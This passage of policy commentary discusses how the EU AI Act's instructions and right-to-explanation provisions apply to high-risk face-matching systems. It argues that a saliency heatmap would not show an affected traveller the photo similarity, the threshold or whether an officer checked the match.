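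The AI Act does not require saliency maps either. Its two closest provisions concern explanation. Instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. People seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can also ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Either the instructions or the explanation might include a heatmap. But a heatmap of a face would not show a wrongly stopped traveller how similar the two photographs were, where the threshold lay or whether an officer had checked the match.
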